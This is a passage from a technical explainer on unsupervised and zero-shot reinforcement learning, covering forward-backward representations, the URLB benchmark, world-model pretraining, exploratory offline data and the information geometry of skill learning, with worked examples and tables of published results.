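Here M belongs to the policy for z, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′. F, the forward part, summarises where the agent will go from s after action a. B, the backward part, summarises how agents get to s′. F and B are each a list of d numbers, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products.

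Once the reward arrives, the agent calculates a task vector by averaging over the data:

z = average of r(s)B(s)

Substituting the split into the formula for Q gives Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·z, so the agent takes the action that maximizes this product. The definition is circular, because F predicts the visits of a policy that F determines. If the split holds exactly for every z, each policy always picks the action with the highest true Q-value under that policy, so it is optimal.

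In the corridor, suppose the data contain each cell equally often, so ρ = 1/3. With three dimensions, B can be (3, 0, 0) for the left cell, (0, 3, 0) for the middle and (0, 0, 3) for the right. A reward of 1 in the left cell then gives z = (1, 0, 0). For this z, F contains the visits of a policy that heads left: (10, 0, 0) after a step left, (9, 1, 0) after waiting and (8.1, 0.9, 1) after a step right. The values are 10, 9 and 8.1. The agent goes left, as before, but the value of 10 for that step is now correct.

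Training needs only recorded moves. At each update, the program draws a random z, a move from s to s′, and an unrelated state s⁺ from the data. It raises the predicted visits from s to s′, where the agent arrived. It also moves the predicted visits from s to s⁺ towards γ times the predicted visits from s′ to s⁺, because the agent takes one more move to reach a later state from s than from s′.

The agent can then handle requests that an agent trained only to reach single goals can't. To make the agent reach a goal while avoiding certain places, Touati and Ollivier take B for the goal and subtract a multiple of B for each forbidden place. This worked in mazes, with a simulated robot arm and in the video game *Ms. Pacman*. Adding B for two goals sends the agent to the nearer one.

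### What compression and missing data cost

With finitely many states and actions, an exact solution exists if d is large enough. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that when rewards can depend on actions as well as states, d must be at least the number of state-action pairs. The room with 25 cells and five actions would need 125 dimensions, and a continuous environment would need infinitely many. With too few dimensions, the error in the predicted optimal values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

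Touati and Ollivier had already given a bound for approximate solutions. If the average error in F·B is ε, the policy's return falls short of the best by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 30ε times the largest reward, while the return itself can't exceed 10 times the largest reward. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 1/3, or about 3% of the average value of 10 that F·B has to match.

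In practice, low dimension mostly blurs the reward. In a small maze, the agent often stopped right next to its goal with d = 25, and the blurring was much weaker with d = 75. *Ms. Pacman* has vastly more screen states, but with about 100 dimensions the agent could navigate to the game's 148 possible goals roughly as well as a method designed for reaching goals. B received only the character's position there, so the designers had assumed that later rewards would depend on location. Touati and Ollivier warn that a reward unrelated to anything in B is treated as zero.

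Missing data can have the same effect. If the training data never include the right-hand cell, a reward there adds nothing to the average that defines z. Touati and Ollivier say that their method doesn't solve exploration.

Missing actions are harder to notice, because the agent may overestimate them. During training, the policy picks the action with the highest predicted value, and if that action isn't in the data, nothing corrects an overestimate. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) removed all leftward moves from a navigation dataset and gave the agents two goals. The forward-backward agent reached neither, while a version that lowers the predicted value of unseen actions reached both. In other tests, predicted values rose as the dataset became smaller and less varied, even though the agents' returns were low.

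### What the agents have achieved

In 2022, Touati and colleagues ran the first broad test. They compared forward-backward representations with ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a half cheetah and a four-legged robot. The agents learned from data that exploration algorithms had already collected. They then received 10,000 states labelled with rewards, or the goal itself in the maze. The test was "zero-shot" in the sense that the agents did no further training after receiving this information.

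The forward-backward agents averaged 81% of the score of TD3, a standard algorithm that trained on the same data with the task's rewards, and 85% on the data collected with RND. The best successor features, which are built to vary smoothly between neighbouring states, averaged 74%. These percentages measure the performance lost by not knowing the reward in advance, but not the performance lost to poor data, since TD3 was limited to the same data. TD3 also did badly on one of the datasets for the four-legged robot.

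*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) showed that much simpler features do about as well. ("Behavioural foundation model" is a common name for agents of this kind.) The paper's method, RLDP, trains an encoder to predict its own features up to five steps ahead from the current features and the actions taken. On its own, this objective makes the features of different states increasingly similar, which reduces the range of rewards they can express, so RLDP adds a penalty that keeps them distinct. It then freezes the encoder's features and learns successor features on top of them.

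The table averages the published scores over four tasks per environment. PSM is another method based on successor measures. All the agents used 512 dimensions.

| Environment | Untrained features | Forward-backward | PSM | RLDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 198 | 764 | 712 | 624 |
| Cheetah | 128 | 377 | 434 | 436 |
| Quadruped | 171 | 554 | 546 | 613 |
| Point mass | 183 | 610 | 629 | 671 |
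| All 16 tasks | 170 | 576 | 580 | 586 |

The three trained methods score about the same overall, and with only four runs each, the differences between their totals mean little. Their scores differ much more on individual tasks. On the walker's flip task, the forward-backward agent scored 977 and RLDP scored 493. RLDP's advantage is clearer on narrow data from agents trained for a single task, where it beat the other methods on five of six tests. Its encoder learns only from actions in the data, so it avoids the overestimates that Jeen found.

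Zheng and colleagues found another weakness in the circular definition. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change the best policy, so it shouldn't change F either. They used this to test whether training had reached a correct solution, and found that forward-backward training can have trouble reaching one. Their alternative learns the visits of one fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and then picks the best first move for each reward. They report errors 100,000 times smaller and zero-shot scores 24% higher on average across ten environments.

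This method loses the guarantee of an optimal policy, even with unlimited dimensions. In the corridor, it would fail from the right-hand cell if the data came from an agent that always moved right. Data from an agent that moved randomly would fix this, so the method probably works best with exploratory data.

Evidence is mixed on whether these agents make good starting points for further training. Zheng and colleagues report that theirs do. Jeen found that agents pretrained on a small random dataset and then fine-tuned on a higher-quality one performed no better than agents trained from scratch on the second dataset.

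### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some tasks, such as covering all states evenly, can't be expressed as a fixed reward function. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends forward-backward representations to any smooth function of a policy's state and action visits. Ordinary forward-backward agents tend to learn policies that never randomise. Such policies fail completely when there is only one state and the task is to use two actions equally.

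The soft version rewards each policy for randomness during training. The length of z controls how random the behaviour is, from uniform at length zero to deterministic at length one. Given a new objective, the program draws 1,024 vectors, estimates the visits that each would produce and keeps the vector that best meets the objective. In theory, the set of policies includes one arbitrarily close to the best for any such objective, but the search is not guaranteed to find it.

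The first tests used a simple environment in which the agent picks a point and stays there. Both methods used an additional model to estimate visits.

| Objective | Forward-backward | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imitate a randomising expert | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Explore evenly | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Obey a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |

The constraint result varied widely across the three runs. Among the larger simulated robots, the soft version increased the joint entropy of the walker's states and actions from 9.86 to 18.01, but the entropy of its states alone only from 12.56 to 13.97. The other robots show the same pattern, so most of the gain comes from more varied actions rather than wider exploration of their surroundings.

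### Hidden information and new environments

All of this assumes that the agent can see the full state. Jeen added noise to the observations and found two failures. If the noisy observations go into B, the agent misidentifies the task. In the corridor, a sensor that confuses the middle with the right could send the agent to the wrong cell. If the noisy observations go into F and the policy, the agent identifies the task correctly but is mistaken about where it is. Jeen's remedy is to add a memory that summarises recent observations and actions. He tested it on robots with noisy or missing observations and on robots whose mass and damping had changed since training.

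A changed environment is harder to handle than a new reward, because the agent's predictions describe one set of rules. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares zero-shot agents with meta-reinforcement learning agents, which train on many rewarded tasks until they can adapt to a new one from a few episodes of experience. The agents were tested in a grid of coloured cells whose layout can change. Zero-shot agents coped with new rewards in a fixed layout, but failed when trained on several layouts at once, because a policy that can't identify the current layout learns an average of them all. The meta-trained agents handled new layouts but needed many different training rewards.

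The combined method, MetaBFM, infers the rules of the current environment from recent experience and adds the result to the state. Two settings let the user choose between zero-shot behaviour, exploration and following the reward as a meta-trained agent would. In one experiment, the agents trained on 10,000 variations of the walker with a reward only for walking. When the reward changed to crouching or walking backwards, an ordinary meta-trained agent did not adapt, while MetaBFM in its zero-shot setting kept improving over many episodes.

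On MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the method matched the meta-trained agent on the 45 training tasks but failed on all five held-out manipulation tasks. It did learn to reach new target positions in all 50 environments, so it can apply familiar movements to a new reward but apparently can't produce unfamiliar ones.

### No preference before the reward

A forward-backward agent has no task vector z until it receives a reward. If z is set to zero, F(s, a, 0)·0 is zero for every action, so the agent has no preference among actions. In both the original training method and the soft version, it then picks actions uniformly at random.

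Such an agent does nothing to avoid moves that cut it off from states it may need later. Suppose the one-way door in the 25-cell room leads right from the centre, so that an agent that goes through it can't return to the three left-hand columns. An agent that starts in the centre and chooses among its five actions with equal probability goes through the door after 75 moves on average. It may have perfect predictions of how to reach all 25 cells from the left side, but they don't affect its actions while z is zero.

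The same predictions would be enough to make the agent careful. F(s, a, z)·z is the best value achievable after taking action a in state s, for the reward that z encodes, so the agent could average it over many possible rewards. In the middle of the corridor, with each cell equally likely to be the goal, waiting has an average value of 9.33 and stepping either way has 9.03. An agent that maximised this average would stay in the middle. But the algorithm doesn't compute this average, and adding it would give the agent a new objective.

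Once the agent has a task, it acts as if that task were permanent. It will go through the one-way door for a slightly better reward even if its designers plan to give it a goal on the left an hour later. When two routes are equally good for the current task, Touati and Ollivier's theory, like Jin and colleagues', allows the agent to take either. In practice, approximation errors would determine which one it takes, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to lead it to the route that avoids the door.

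Learning to serve many rewards doesn't seem to encourage varied behaviour during training either. Grigsby and colleagues note that when zero-shot agents collect their own data, their behaviour tends to collapse into a narrow range. MetaBFM prevents this by adding a reward for exploration.

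## Whether pretraining speeds later learning, and what carries the benefit

Most pretraining experiments, unlike zero-shot tests, let the agent practise after the reward is revealed. Until 2021 their results were hard to compare, because each paper used its own tasks, budgets and learning algorithm. Laskin and colleagues built URLB, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, to test eight methods in the same way.

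### How URLB works

The benchmark has three simulated bodies with four tasks each. The walker, a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane, has to stand, walk, run or flip. The quadruped has to stand, walk, run or jump. Jaco, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper, has to reach one of four positions.

The study tests eight pretraining methods: ICM, RND, Disagreement, APT, ProtoRL, DIAYN, APS and a version of state marginal matching that also learns skills. Each agent pretrains on one body for up to 2 million steps, and the program saves a copy after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps. Each copy then trains for 100,000 steps on each of that body's tasks. With ten random seeds and two kinds of input, the study needed nearly 8,000 runs.

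All eight methods use the same actor-critic algorithm, DDPG, or its relative DrQ-v2 when the input is an image, so differences in score come from the intrinsic reward. The ranking might change with another algorithm, though, since the benefit of empowerment pretraining in grid worlds varied a good deal between algorithms.

The agent sees either coordinate states, such as joint positions and speeds, or camera images. States give it a near-perfect description of its situation, so any benefit from pretraining must come mostly from learned behaviour. With images, the agent also has to learn which features matter.

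The fine-tuning budget is short, at 100 episodes of 1,000 steps for the walker. This favours an agent that can already balance, and we can learn little from it about whether pretraining improves the performance an agent eventually reaches.

The score is the agent's return after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, divided by the return of an agent trained on the task's own reward for 2 million steps. Laskin and colleagues consider the benchmark solved when a method scores close to 100%. They justify this demanding standard by assuming that reward-free interaction is unlimited, so the score does not account for the amount of pretraining. The baseline is an agent that starts with random weights and trains for the same number of steps as fine-tuning.

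Like other scores from the two-phase protocol, this one is evidence of ability and doesn't measure option-keeping.

### What the first results showed

None of the eight methods solved URLB in 2021. The best reached 40 to 70% of the supervised scores. When agents learned from states, starting from random weights was competitive with most of the methods. When agents learned from images instead of states, most methods lost 20 to 50% of their performance.

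These summaries average over very different results. The table shows raw returns on three of the twelve tasks after 2 million steps of pretraining.

| Task | Input | Random weights | Disagreement | RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | States | 748 | 782 | 828 |
| Quadruped, walk | States | 229 | 721 | 826 |
| Jaco, reach bottom left | States | 72 | 134 | 101 |
| Walker, walk | Images | 141 | 424 | 321 |
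| Quadruped, walk | Images | 151 | 145 | 294 |
| Jaco, reach bottom left | Images | 23 | 106 | 39 |

The walker learns to walk from state observations within 100,000 steps almost as well without pretraining, so pretraining can add little. The quadruped has more joints to coordinate, and both methods more than triple the score of an agent that starts from random weights. ICM, which Laskin and colleagues put in the same family as the other two, scored only 143 on the quadruped task, well below the agent with random weights. The family's average score is therefore a poor guide to how any one of its methods performs.

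Longer pretraining often didn't help. Laskin and colleagues compared three families of methods on three bodies with two kinds of input, and in 9 of the 18 comparisons performance stayed flat or fell as pretraining continued. They regarded this as perhaps the biggest drawback of the methods. On the walker's walk task with state inputs, for example, ICM, Disagreement, RND and APT scored between 805 and 911 after 100,000 steps of pretraining, but between 713 and 828 after 2 million. One plausible reason is that a novelty bonus rewards unfamiliar behavior, so once ordinary walking has become familiar, the policy learns to do other things.

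Skill methods trailed the others overall. Laskin and colleagues suspect that the skill inputs were too small, with 16 skills for DIAYN and vectors of 4 to 10 numbers for the other two methods. They also note that some popular simulators end an episode when the robot falls, which favors skills that keep it upright and so helps prepare it for later tasks. URLB episodes have a fixed length, so a robot can make its skills distinguishable by lying on the ground in different poses.

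Later results fit this explanation. *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a one-legged hopper to the benchmark. DIAYN scored less than 11 on each of the hopper's four tasks, while RND scored between 83 and 267.

But the conclusion about skill methods was too broad even in 2021. After only 100,000 steps of pretraining, APS had the highest score on all four quadruped tasks from states. It scored 664 on walking, and the next best method scored 265. Results from CIC, published the following year, contradicted the conclusion more clearly. *SEMDICE* (2025) reports a rerun of the 12 tasks with ten seeds each, in which its own method for maximising state entropy still did worse than CIC.

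### Adding a model of the dynamics

In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) scored close to the ceiling with images as input, using Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model. The model compresses each image into a short internal state and learns to predict the next state from the current one and the action. Once the task is known, another part of the model learns to predict rewards. The agent can then practise on sequences the model predicts, without acting in the environment.

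| Agent | Pretraining | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | None | 17.7% |
| DrQ-v2 | Disagreement | 39.0% |
| Dreamer | None | 28.2% |
| Dreamer | Plan2Explore | 76.6% |
| Dreamer, keeping only selected parts | Plan2Explore | 83.1% |
| The same, with planning | Plan2Explore | 88.9% |
| The same, with planning | Latent Bayesian surprise | 93.6% |

Plan2Explore is a version of Disagreement for world models, so the first four rows are close to a controlled comparison. Pretraining added 21 percentage points to the agent without a world model and 48 to the agent with one. Without pretraining, the world model added only 11 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining pretraining with a world model.

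The last rows include two other changes, a planner and a different intrinsic reward called latent Bayesian surprise. The planner samples many action sequences, some from the learned policy, and uses the model to predict their outcomes. It shifts its sampling towards the most promising sequences, repeats this a few times, and takes the first action of the resulting plan. Latent Bayesian surprise rewards the agent for observations that change the model's probability estimates.

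With Dreamer, longer pretraining improved the overall performance of every family of methods. Rajeswar and colleagues think it often failed to do so before because, in an agent without a model, every pretrained part depends on the intrinsic reward, which is removed when the task arrives. A model of how the body moves is still correct under the new reward.

The average of 93.6% includes some tasks on which the agent did worse. On the quadruped's run task, it scored 642, compared with 904 for a supervised Dreamer agent trained on that task for 2 million steps. On the walker's run task, it scored 596 and the supervised agent scored 724. Results like those on the walker's flip task, where it scored 938 and the supervised agent scored 778, raise the average.

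Rajeswar and colleagues also warn that the environment is almost identical in pretraining and fine-tuning, which makes URLB easier for agents that learn a model. To see how much this matters, they pretrained agents in the normal simulation, then fine-tuned them with delays, sensor noise and altered bodies. The pretrained agents still did better than agents trained from scratch for 100,000 steps. On the quadruped's easy and medium settings, the pretrained agent also beat one trained from scratch for a million steps. But the test used the same two kinds of body and the same walking task, so it covers modest changes, not new environments.

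### The tests that followed

URLB became less useful for comparing the best agents once agents learning from images scored near the ceiling, but researchers have kept using its tasks. Scores are hard to compare between papers, even for the same method. On the quadruped's walk task, learning from states, Disagreement scored 721 in the original study, but *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* reports 382. The corresponding scores for RND were 826 and 545. Settings can differ in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the SEMDICE experiments used networks with 256 hidden units per layer, while URLB used 1,024. A claim to have beaten an older method therefore means little unless the researchers reran that method for the same paper.

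*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests zero-shot performance from images on 16 tasks, using datasets that four exploration methods had already collected. All the agents train on the same experience, so the test compares how well they learn from it, not how well they explore.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) uses procedurally generated, random grid worlds that the agent sees only in part. It separately tests how well the pretrained policy explores, how well it adapts with little experience, and whether it is a good starting point for longer fine-tuning. URLB combines the first two into one number and doesn't test the third.

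Keller and colleagues made a similar distinction when they compared their 24 intrinsic rewards. They report two measures that could each count as faster learning: how much pretraining improves an agent's score after a fixed amount of practice, and how much practice it saves in reaching a given score. The two measures tend to agree but can rank methods differently. For the walker with coordinate states, RND gave the largest improvement after a fixed amount of practice, while ICM saved the most practice.

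Their results also depended heavily on the environment. On 25 standard control tasks with coordinate states, many methods matched a supervised agent before any practice on the task. In Craftax, where the agent has to gather materials and combine them into tools, the best method reached 51% of the supervised score, and many of the entropy and skill methods gave no benefit. Keller and colleagues attribute this mainly to the long chains of steps in Craftax, since vision alone had caused much less trouble on the walker.

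### Which parts are worth keeping

A pretrained agent can transfer several things to a later task, and a higher score alone doesn't show which of them helped. In the URLB experiments that used states as input, the agents already had good features, had no model to transfer, and discarded their stored data. When RND raised the quadruped's score from 229 to 826, the benefit must therefore have come from the weights of the actor (the network that chooses actions) and the critic (the network that estimates future reward). The hidden layers of these networks also contain features, so even this result doesn't fully separate the effect of learned behaviour from that of learned features.

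Rajeswar and colleagues separated the effects of the pretrained parts more directly by copying different combinations of them into the agent before fine-tuning. They repeated this for every intrinsic reward they had tested.

The world model gave the largest improvement. Keeping the critic made results worse in every case, probably because a critic trained to predict novelty bonuses gives wrong estimates for a walking task. The original URLB agents kept their critics, which may have contributed to their disappointing scores.

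Keeping the actor helped slightly on the walker and a great deal on the quadruped, where nearly every movement changes the reward, so an agent that already moves about gets useful feedback immediately. It hurt performance on Jaco, where the arm is rewarded only near its target. Exploration had taught the arm to move far from its starting position, and it kept doing so even when the target was close.

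In this small example, the arm's habit of moving far away outlasted the reward that produced it and lowered the arm's score while it trained on a different reward. The experiment lasted only 100,000 steps, so it can't show whether the habit would eventually fade. Moving far away is also not the same as keeping options open.

Rajeswar and colleagues also tested how complete the pretrained model was. They trained a reward predictor in advance, which breaks URLB's rules, and let the agent plan without fine-tuning. It did better than a Dreamer agent trained from scratch for 100,000 steps, but much worse than it did after fine-tuning. The more fine-tuning changed the model's predictions on a task, the worse the original model generally did relative to the fine-tuned one, with a correlation of −0.62 over the 12 tasks. Pretraining seems to give the agent a good approximation of the dynamics that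 still needs correcting in the parts relevant to a task.

Keller and colleagues restart the policy in their adaptation tests. They got their best result in Craftax with an intrinsic reward called Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life. After 500,000 steps on the task, the pretrained agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent trained from scratch.

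It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from the model, because the agent also kept its stored experience. The new reward predictor trains on that experience before the agent takes its first step on the task, so it presumably has access to task rewards for what the agent did while exploring. An agent trained from scratch starts without this data. Rajeswar and colleagues found that knowing the reward during pretraining made little difference on the walker and the quadruped but helped on Jaco, where rewards are harder to find. Craftax rewards are also hard to find, so the stored experience could help a lot there.

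Another experiment by Keller and colleagues shows that a well-trained policy can be a worse starting point than a nearly untrained one. They varied how long the new policy trained inside the frozen model before it trained on the real task. On the walker, more training in the model improved performance both before and after training on the real task. In Craftax, 50,000 updates in the model gave better initial performance than 5,000 but worse performance after training on the real task, and 500,000 made that later performance worse still. They suggest that the model was accurate in familiar situations but poor at predicting the steps needed for further progress, so extra training in the model committed the policy to behaviour suited to the familiar situations.

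Features are the hardest part to isolate, because a world model learns its features and its predictions together. When the walker learned from images instead of states, its score without pretraining fell from 748 to 141, or 81%, while its score after pretraining with Disagreement fell by 46%. This suggests that pretraining made up for part of what the agent lost by having to interpret images. On the quadruped, however, the same method helped greatly with states but not with images. Its exploration probably produced useful behaviour with states but failed to produce useful features with images, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

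### Keeping only the data

In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) kept only the record of what the agent did during exploration. In their procedure, ExORL, an agent first explores without reward to collect a dataset, usually of a million steps. ExORL then computes the task's reward for every recorded step, and a new agent learns the task from the dataset alone.

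Some algorithms avoid overestimating the value of actions missing from the data, either by keeping the agent close to the recorded behaviour or by lowering the value estimates for unfamiliar actions. Yarats and colleagues compared three of these algorithms with TD3, which has no such protection, and with imitation of the recorded actions. They collected the data with the eight URLB methods and with random actions.

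TD3 usually did best on exploratory data. These data contain many different actions in similar situations, so fewer overestimates of an action's value go uncorrected. The agent can also combine parts of different recorded episodes. The protective algorithms did better on data from an agent that had been learning a single task, which is the kind of data they were designed for. On exploratory data, staying close to the recorded behaviour means copying an agent that wasn't trying to do the task.

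A single walker dataset was enough to nearly solve standing and walking, and gave a reasonable but far from optimal result on running. Across standing, walking, running and flipping, agents that learned from exploratory data scored 106% higher on average than agents that learned from the stored experience of a TD3 agent that had learned to stand. The standing agent's data worked well for standing but poorly for the other three tasks.

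Adding a novelty bonus to the task reward helped in some cases. Data from an agent learning to stand with this bonus transferred to walking, which includes standing. But data from a cheetah robot learning to run forwards with the bonus was poor for learning to run backwards, which involves very different states. Mixing datasets worked better. When a quarter of the episodes came from reward-free exploration and the rest from an agent learning one task, TD3 did nearly as well on the new task as it did with exploratory data alone.

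These experiments show that data alone can provide much of the benefit, and that the best exploration method depends on whether the agent keeps the pretrained networks or the collected data. On URLB's walker walk task from states, ICM's pretrained networks scored 713 after fine-tuning, while networks that started from random weights scored 748. But when Yarats and colleagues collected large walker datasets, of up to 10 million steps, ICM's were the best. It seems that a policy that keeps seeking new states can be a bad starting point for fine-tuning and still collect useful data. The two studies used different learning algorithms and budgets, so this comparison is only suggestive.

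ExORL makes the strong assumption that the designers can compute the reward for every recorded step. This gives the new agent a million labelled examples, whereas a URLB agent observes the reward on only 100,000 steps and has to find it by acting. ExORL is a fair model of cases where the designers can write the reward as a formula, but less so of cases where they have to judge each outcome by hand.

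### Counting the cost of pretraining

Whether pretraining saves steps depends on whether the steps taken without reward are counted. In Craftax, Keller and colleagues pretrained an agent for 5 million steps without reward, then trained it on the task for 500,000 steps. An agent trained from scratch needed about 3.11 million steps to match it. They describe this as a 6.22-fold improvement in efficiency, which is correct if only steps on the task are counted. If pretraining is included, the total for a single task rose from about 3.11 million steps to 5.5 million.

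Pretraining soon reduces the total number of training steps if several tasks share it. With two tasks of similar difficulty, the total would be 6 million steps with pretraining and 6.22 million without. This estimate probably overstates the benefit, because Never Give Up was the best of 24 intrinsic rewards, each of which the researchers combined with three kinds of world model. A designer who had to choose before seeing the results could easily have picked a worse combination.

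The same calculation applies to URLB. Preparing one body for its four tasks takes 2 million steps of pretraining and 400,000 of fine-tuning, or 600,000 steps per task. Training four supervised agents for 2 million steps each takes 8 million. Rajeswar and colleagues' agent therefore gets most of the supervised performance with 30% of the interaction. A more demanding baseline would be an agent trained from scratch for 600,000 steps on each task, since supervised agents often do most of their learning well before 2 million steps. URLB's baseline, trained from scratch for 100,000 steps, is much easier to beat.

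Another useful baseline is an agent pretrained on random actions, because it separates the value of an intrinsic reward from the value of having any experience. Rajeswar and colleagues' method clearly did better than this baseline on the easy and medium versions of their altered environments. On the original Jaco tasks, however, random actions and skill methods worked better than methods that reward novelty or coverage.

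### Does reaching more states help?

URLB didn't measure its agents' coverage, so it can't confirm the common claim that agents adapt faster after reaching many states. Laskin and colleagues considered measuring the diversity of the agents' data but decided that no general method was available. Most of the evidence therefore compares agents rewarded for coverage with agents that weren't, and the reward can change things besides coverage.

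The summary holds best when an agent has a complicated body, would otherwise start from nothing, and keeps its data or its world model. The quadruped results fit this pattern, as does the advantage of exploratory data over single-task data. Rajeswar and colleagues also computed the intrinsic reward that the pretrained agent would have given to expert recordings of each task. A low reward presumably means that the agent was already familiar with those states. For latent Bayesian surprise, tasks with lower intrinsic rewards tended to have higher scores after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.60. The correlation was −0.54 for ICM, −0.34 for Plan2Explore and almost zero for RND. Only the correlation for latent Bayesian surprise is statistically significant, and with 12 tasks and four methods that is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that familiarity with the states a task uses matters more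 than the total number of states visited.

In the ExORL experiments, random actions produced better data for the Jaco arm than any of the eight exploration methods. Yarats and colleagues explain that the exploration methods moved the arm outside its workspace, where there was no reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. The exploration methods probably covered more states, but too few of them were relevant. On the cheetah's run task, no dataset came close to supporting an optimal policy, probably because exploration had produced too little experience of running fast.

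Features also determine which states count as new. APT and ProtoRL have nearly the same aim and differ mainly in how they learn features. Across nine settings, Keller and colleagues found an average gain of 25.8% from ProtoRL, the best result in their study, and a loss of 1.7% from their version of APT, one of the worst.

Even with the right kind of coverage, skills must also work from new starting points, and METRA's did not. In the GenDa study, Park and colleagues call coverage "necessary but insufficient", and longer pretraining didn't reliably solve the problem. When they extended GenDa's pretraining on the humanoid from 2 million to 10 million steps, success in a hard maze rose from 0.14 to 0.41, but success from random starting points fell from 0.77 to 0.68, a drop that could be chance.

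Broad coverage may also not be strictly necessary. Random actions can be adequate preparation when the task lies near the starting point, and on the walker's walk task even random data became more useful as Yarats and colleagues collected more of it. An agent needs experience of the states its later task will involve, and broad coverage is one way to get that experience when nobody knows which states those are.

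## Which unknown tasks the preparation assumes

Suppose an agent has to wait in the 25-cell room before it learns where its goal is. The centre is the best place to wait if every cell is equally likely to be the goal. But if people nearly always put the goal in the top left corner, the agent would do better to wait there. The best preparation therefore depends on whether the designer takes an "unknown" task to mean the worst possible one, one drawn from a list of equally likely tasks, or one that people tend to ask for.

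### Policies as points, rewards as directions

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues analyse the worst case. They represent each policy by its state occupancy. With three states, an occupancy is three numbers that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle.

The environment's rules make some points unachievable. If two occupancies are achievable, so is any mixture of them, because the agent can start each episode by choosing at random between the two policies that produce them. The achievable points therefore form a polytope, a solid shape with flat sides and corners.

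For example, suppose an agent pulls one of three levers. The lever drops it into one of three cells, where it stays. The table shows the occupancy for each lever, counting from when the agent lands.

| Lever | Left cell | Middle cell | Right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The achievable occupancies form a triangle with A, B and C at its corners. A reward function is also three numbers, one per cell, and acts as a direction. A policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction, and a corner is always furthest, sometimes tied with other points. Every reward therefore has an optimal policy at a corner, and every corner is optimal for some reward. A is best for a reward in the left cell, B for one in the right cell and C for one in the middle.

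### The best start for the worst reward

Eysenbach and colleagues define the cost of adapting from a starting occupancy ρ to a reward r as

AdaptationObjective(ρ, r) = min over ρ* of { max over ρ⁺ of E_ρ⁺[r] − E_ρ*[r] + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ) }

Here ρ⁺ is the best achievable occupancy for the reward, and ρ* is the one the agent adopts after adapting. The difference between their expected rewards is the regret. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes the agent for moving away from its starting occupancy.

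Their main result, Theorem 4.1, is

min over ρ of max over r of AdaptationObjective(ρ, r) = max over p(z) of I(s; z)

The left side is the lowest loss an agent can guarantee when an adversary picks the reward. The right side is the skill-learning objective, which is the maximum mutual information between skills and states over all distributions of skills. The best starting occupancy is the average occupancy of those skills, which the agent can produce by running a randomly chosen skill.

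In the lever example, mutual information is highest when the agent uses A and B half the time each, which gives an average occupancy of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Whatever the reward, the agent can then switch to the best policy, which leaves no regret, so its only loss is the divergence. This is 0.55 nats for A or B and 0.10 for C, so the agent never loses more than 0.55.

An adversary can cause almost all of that loss by setting the reward to 0.69 in the left cell and zero in the middle, with a huge penalty on the right. The agent's best response is then to switch completely to A. A different starting point would be further from A or from B. If the agent started with lever C, for instance, the worst-case loss would be 0.65 nats.

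### The corners that skills miss

Mutual information equals the average divergence of the skills from their average. Maximising it therefore favours extreme policies. The skills the agent uses all end up at corners, equally far from the average, and each is optimal for some reward.

Lever C is also a corner, but it is too close to the average to be worth including. Using all three levers equally would reduce the mutual information from 0.55 to 0.39 nats. The agent therefore learns only two distinct skills, A and B, and learns copies of them if the designers ask for more. If the reward is in the middle cell, each skill earns half as much as lever C would. Eysenbach and colleagues give a similar example, with three states but only two distinct skills.

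They also prove that the number of distinct skills can't exceed the number of states unless extra corners happen to be equally far from the average. The number of corners can be far larger, up to the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. For the 25-cell room, that means at most 25 skills, while the upper limit on corners is about 3 × 10¹⁷.

Two obvious remedies don't solve the problem. Including actions in the mutual information allows more skills, but in one of the paper's examples they still covered three of six corners. Training a policy for each state-action pair can also miss policies that are optimal for broader rewards. In *Task Adaptation from Skills*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) replace KL divergence with Wasserstein distance, which METRA's theory also uses. They report that one of their algorithms can in theory discover every policy that might be optimal.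 However, there could be far too many of these policies to learn.

The theorem therefore supports starting from the average of the skills. It gives much less support to the common practice of trying each skill and keeping the best, since the learned skills may not include the best one for a new reward.

The adaptation step is also idealised. It is equivalent to one exact step of natural gradient descent, which here measures distance between distributions over states. A real agent changes the weights of its policy and has to explore to find out how each change affects the states it visits. The theorem does not count this exploration or the effort of finding the reward. It also treats skills as completely separate policies, whereas practical methods use one network for all of them. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the model of adaptation as somewhat unrealistic.

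### Uniform over what?

Nobody normally chooses rewards to defeat an agent, so preparing for the worst case may be too cautious. The agent could instead prepare for the average over all tasks, treating each as equally likely. In the room this seems simple, since each cell has a 1 in 25 chance of being the goal.

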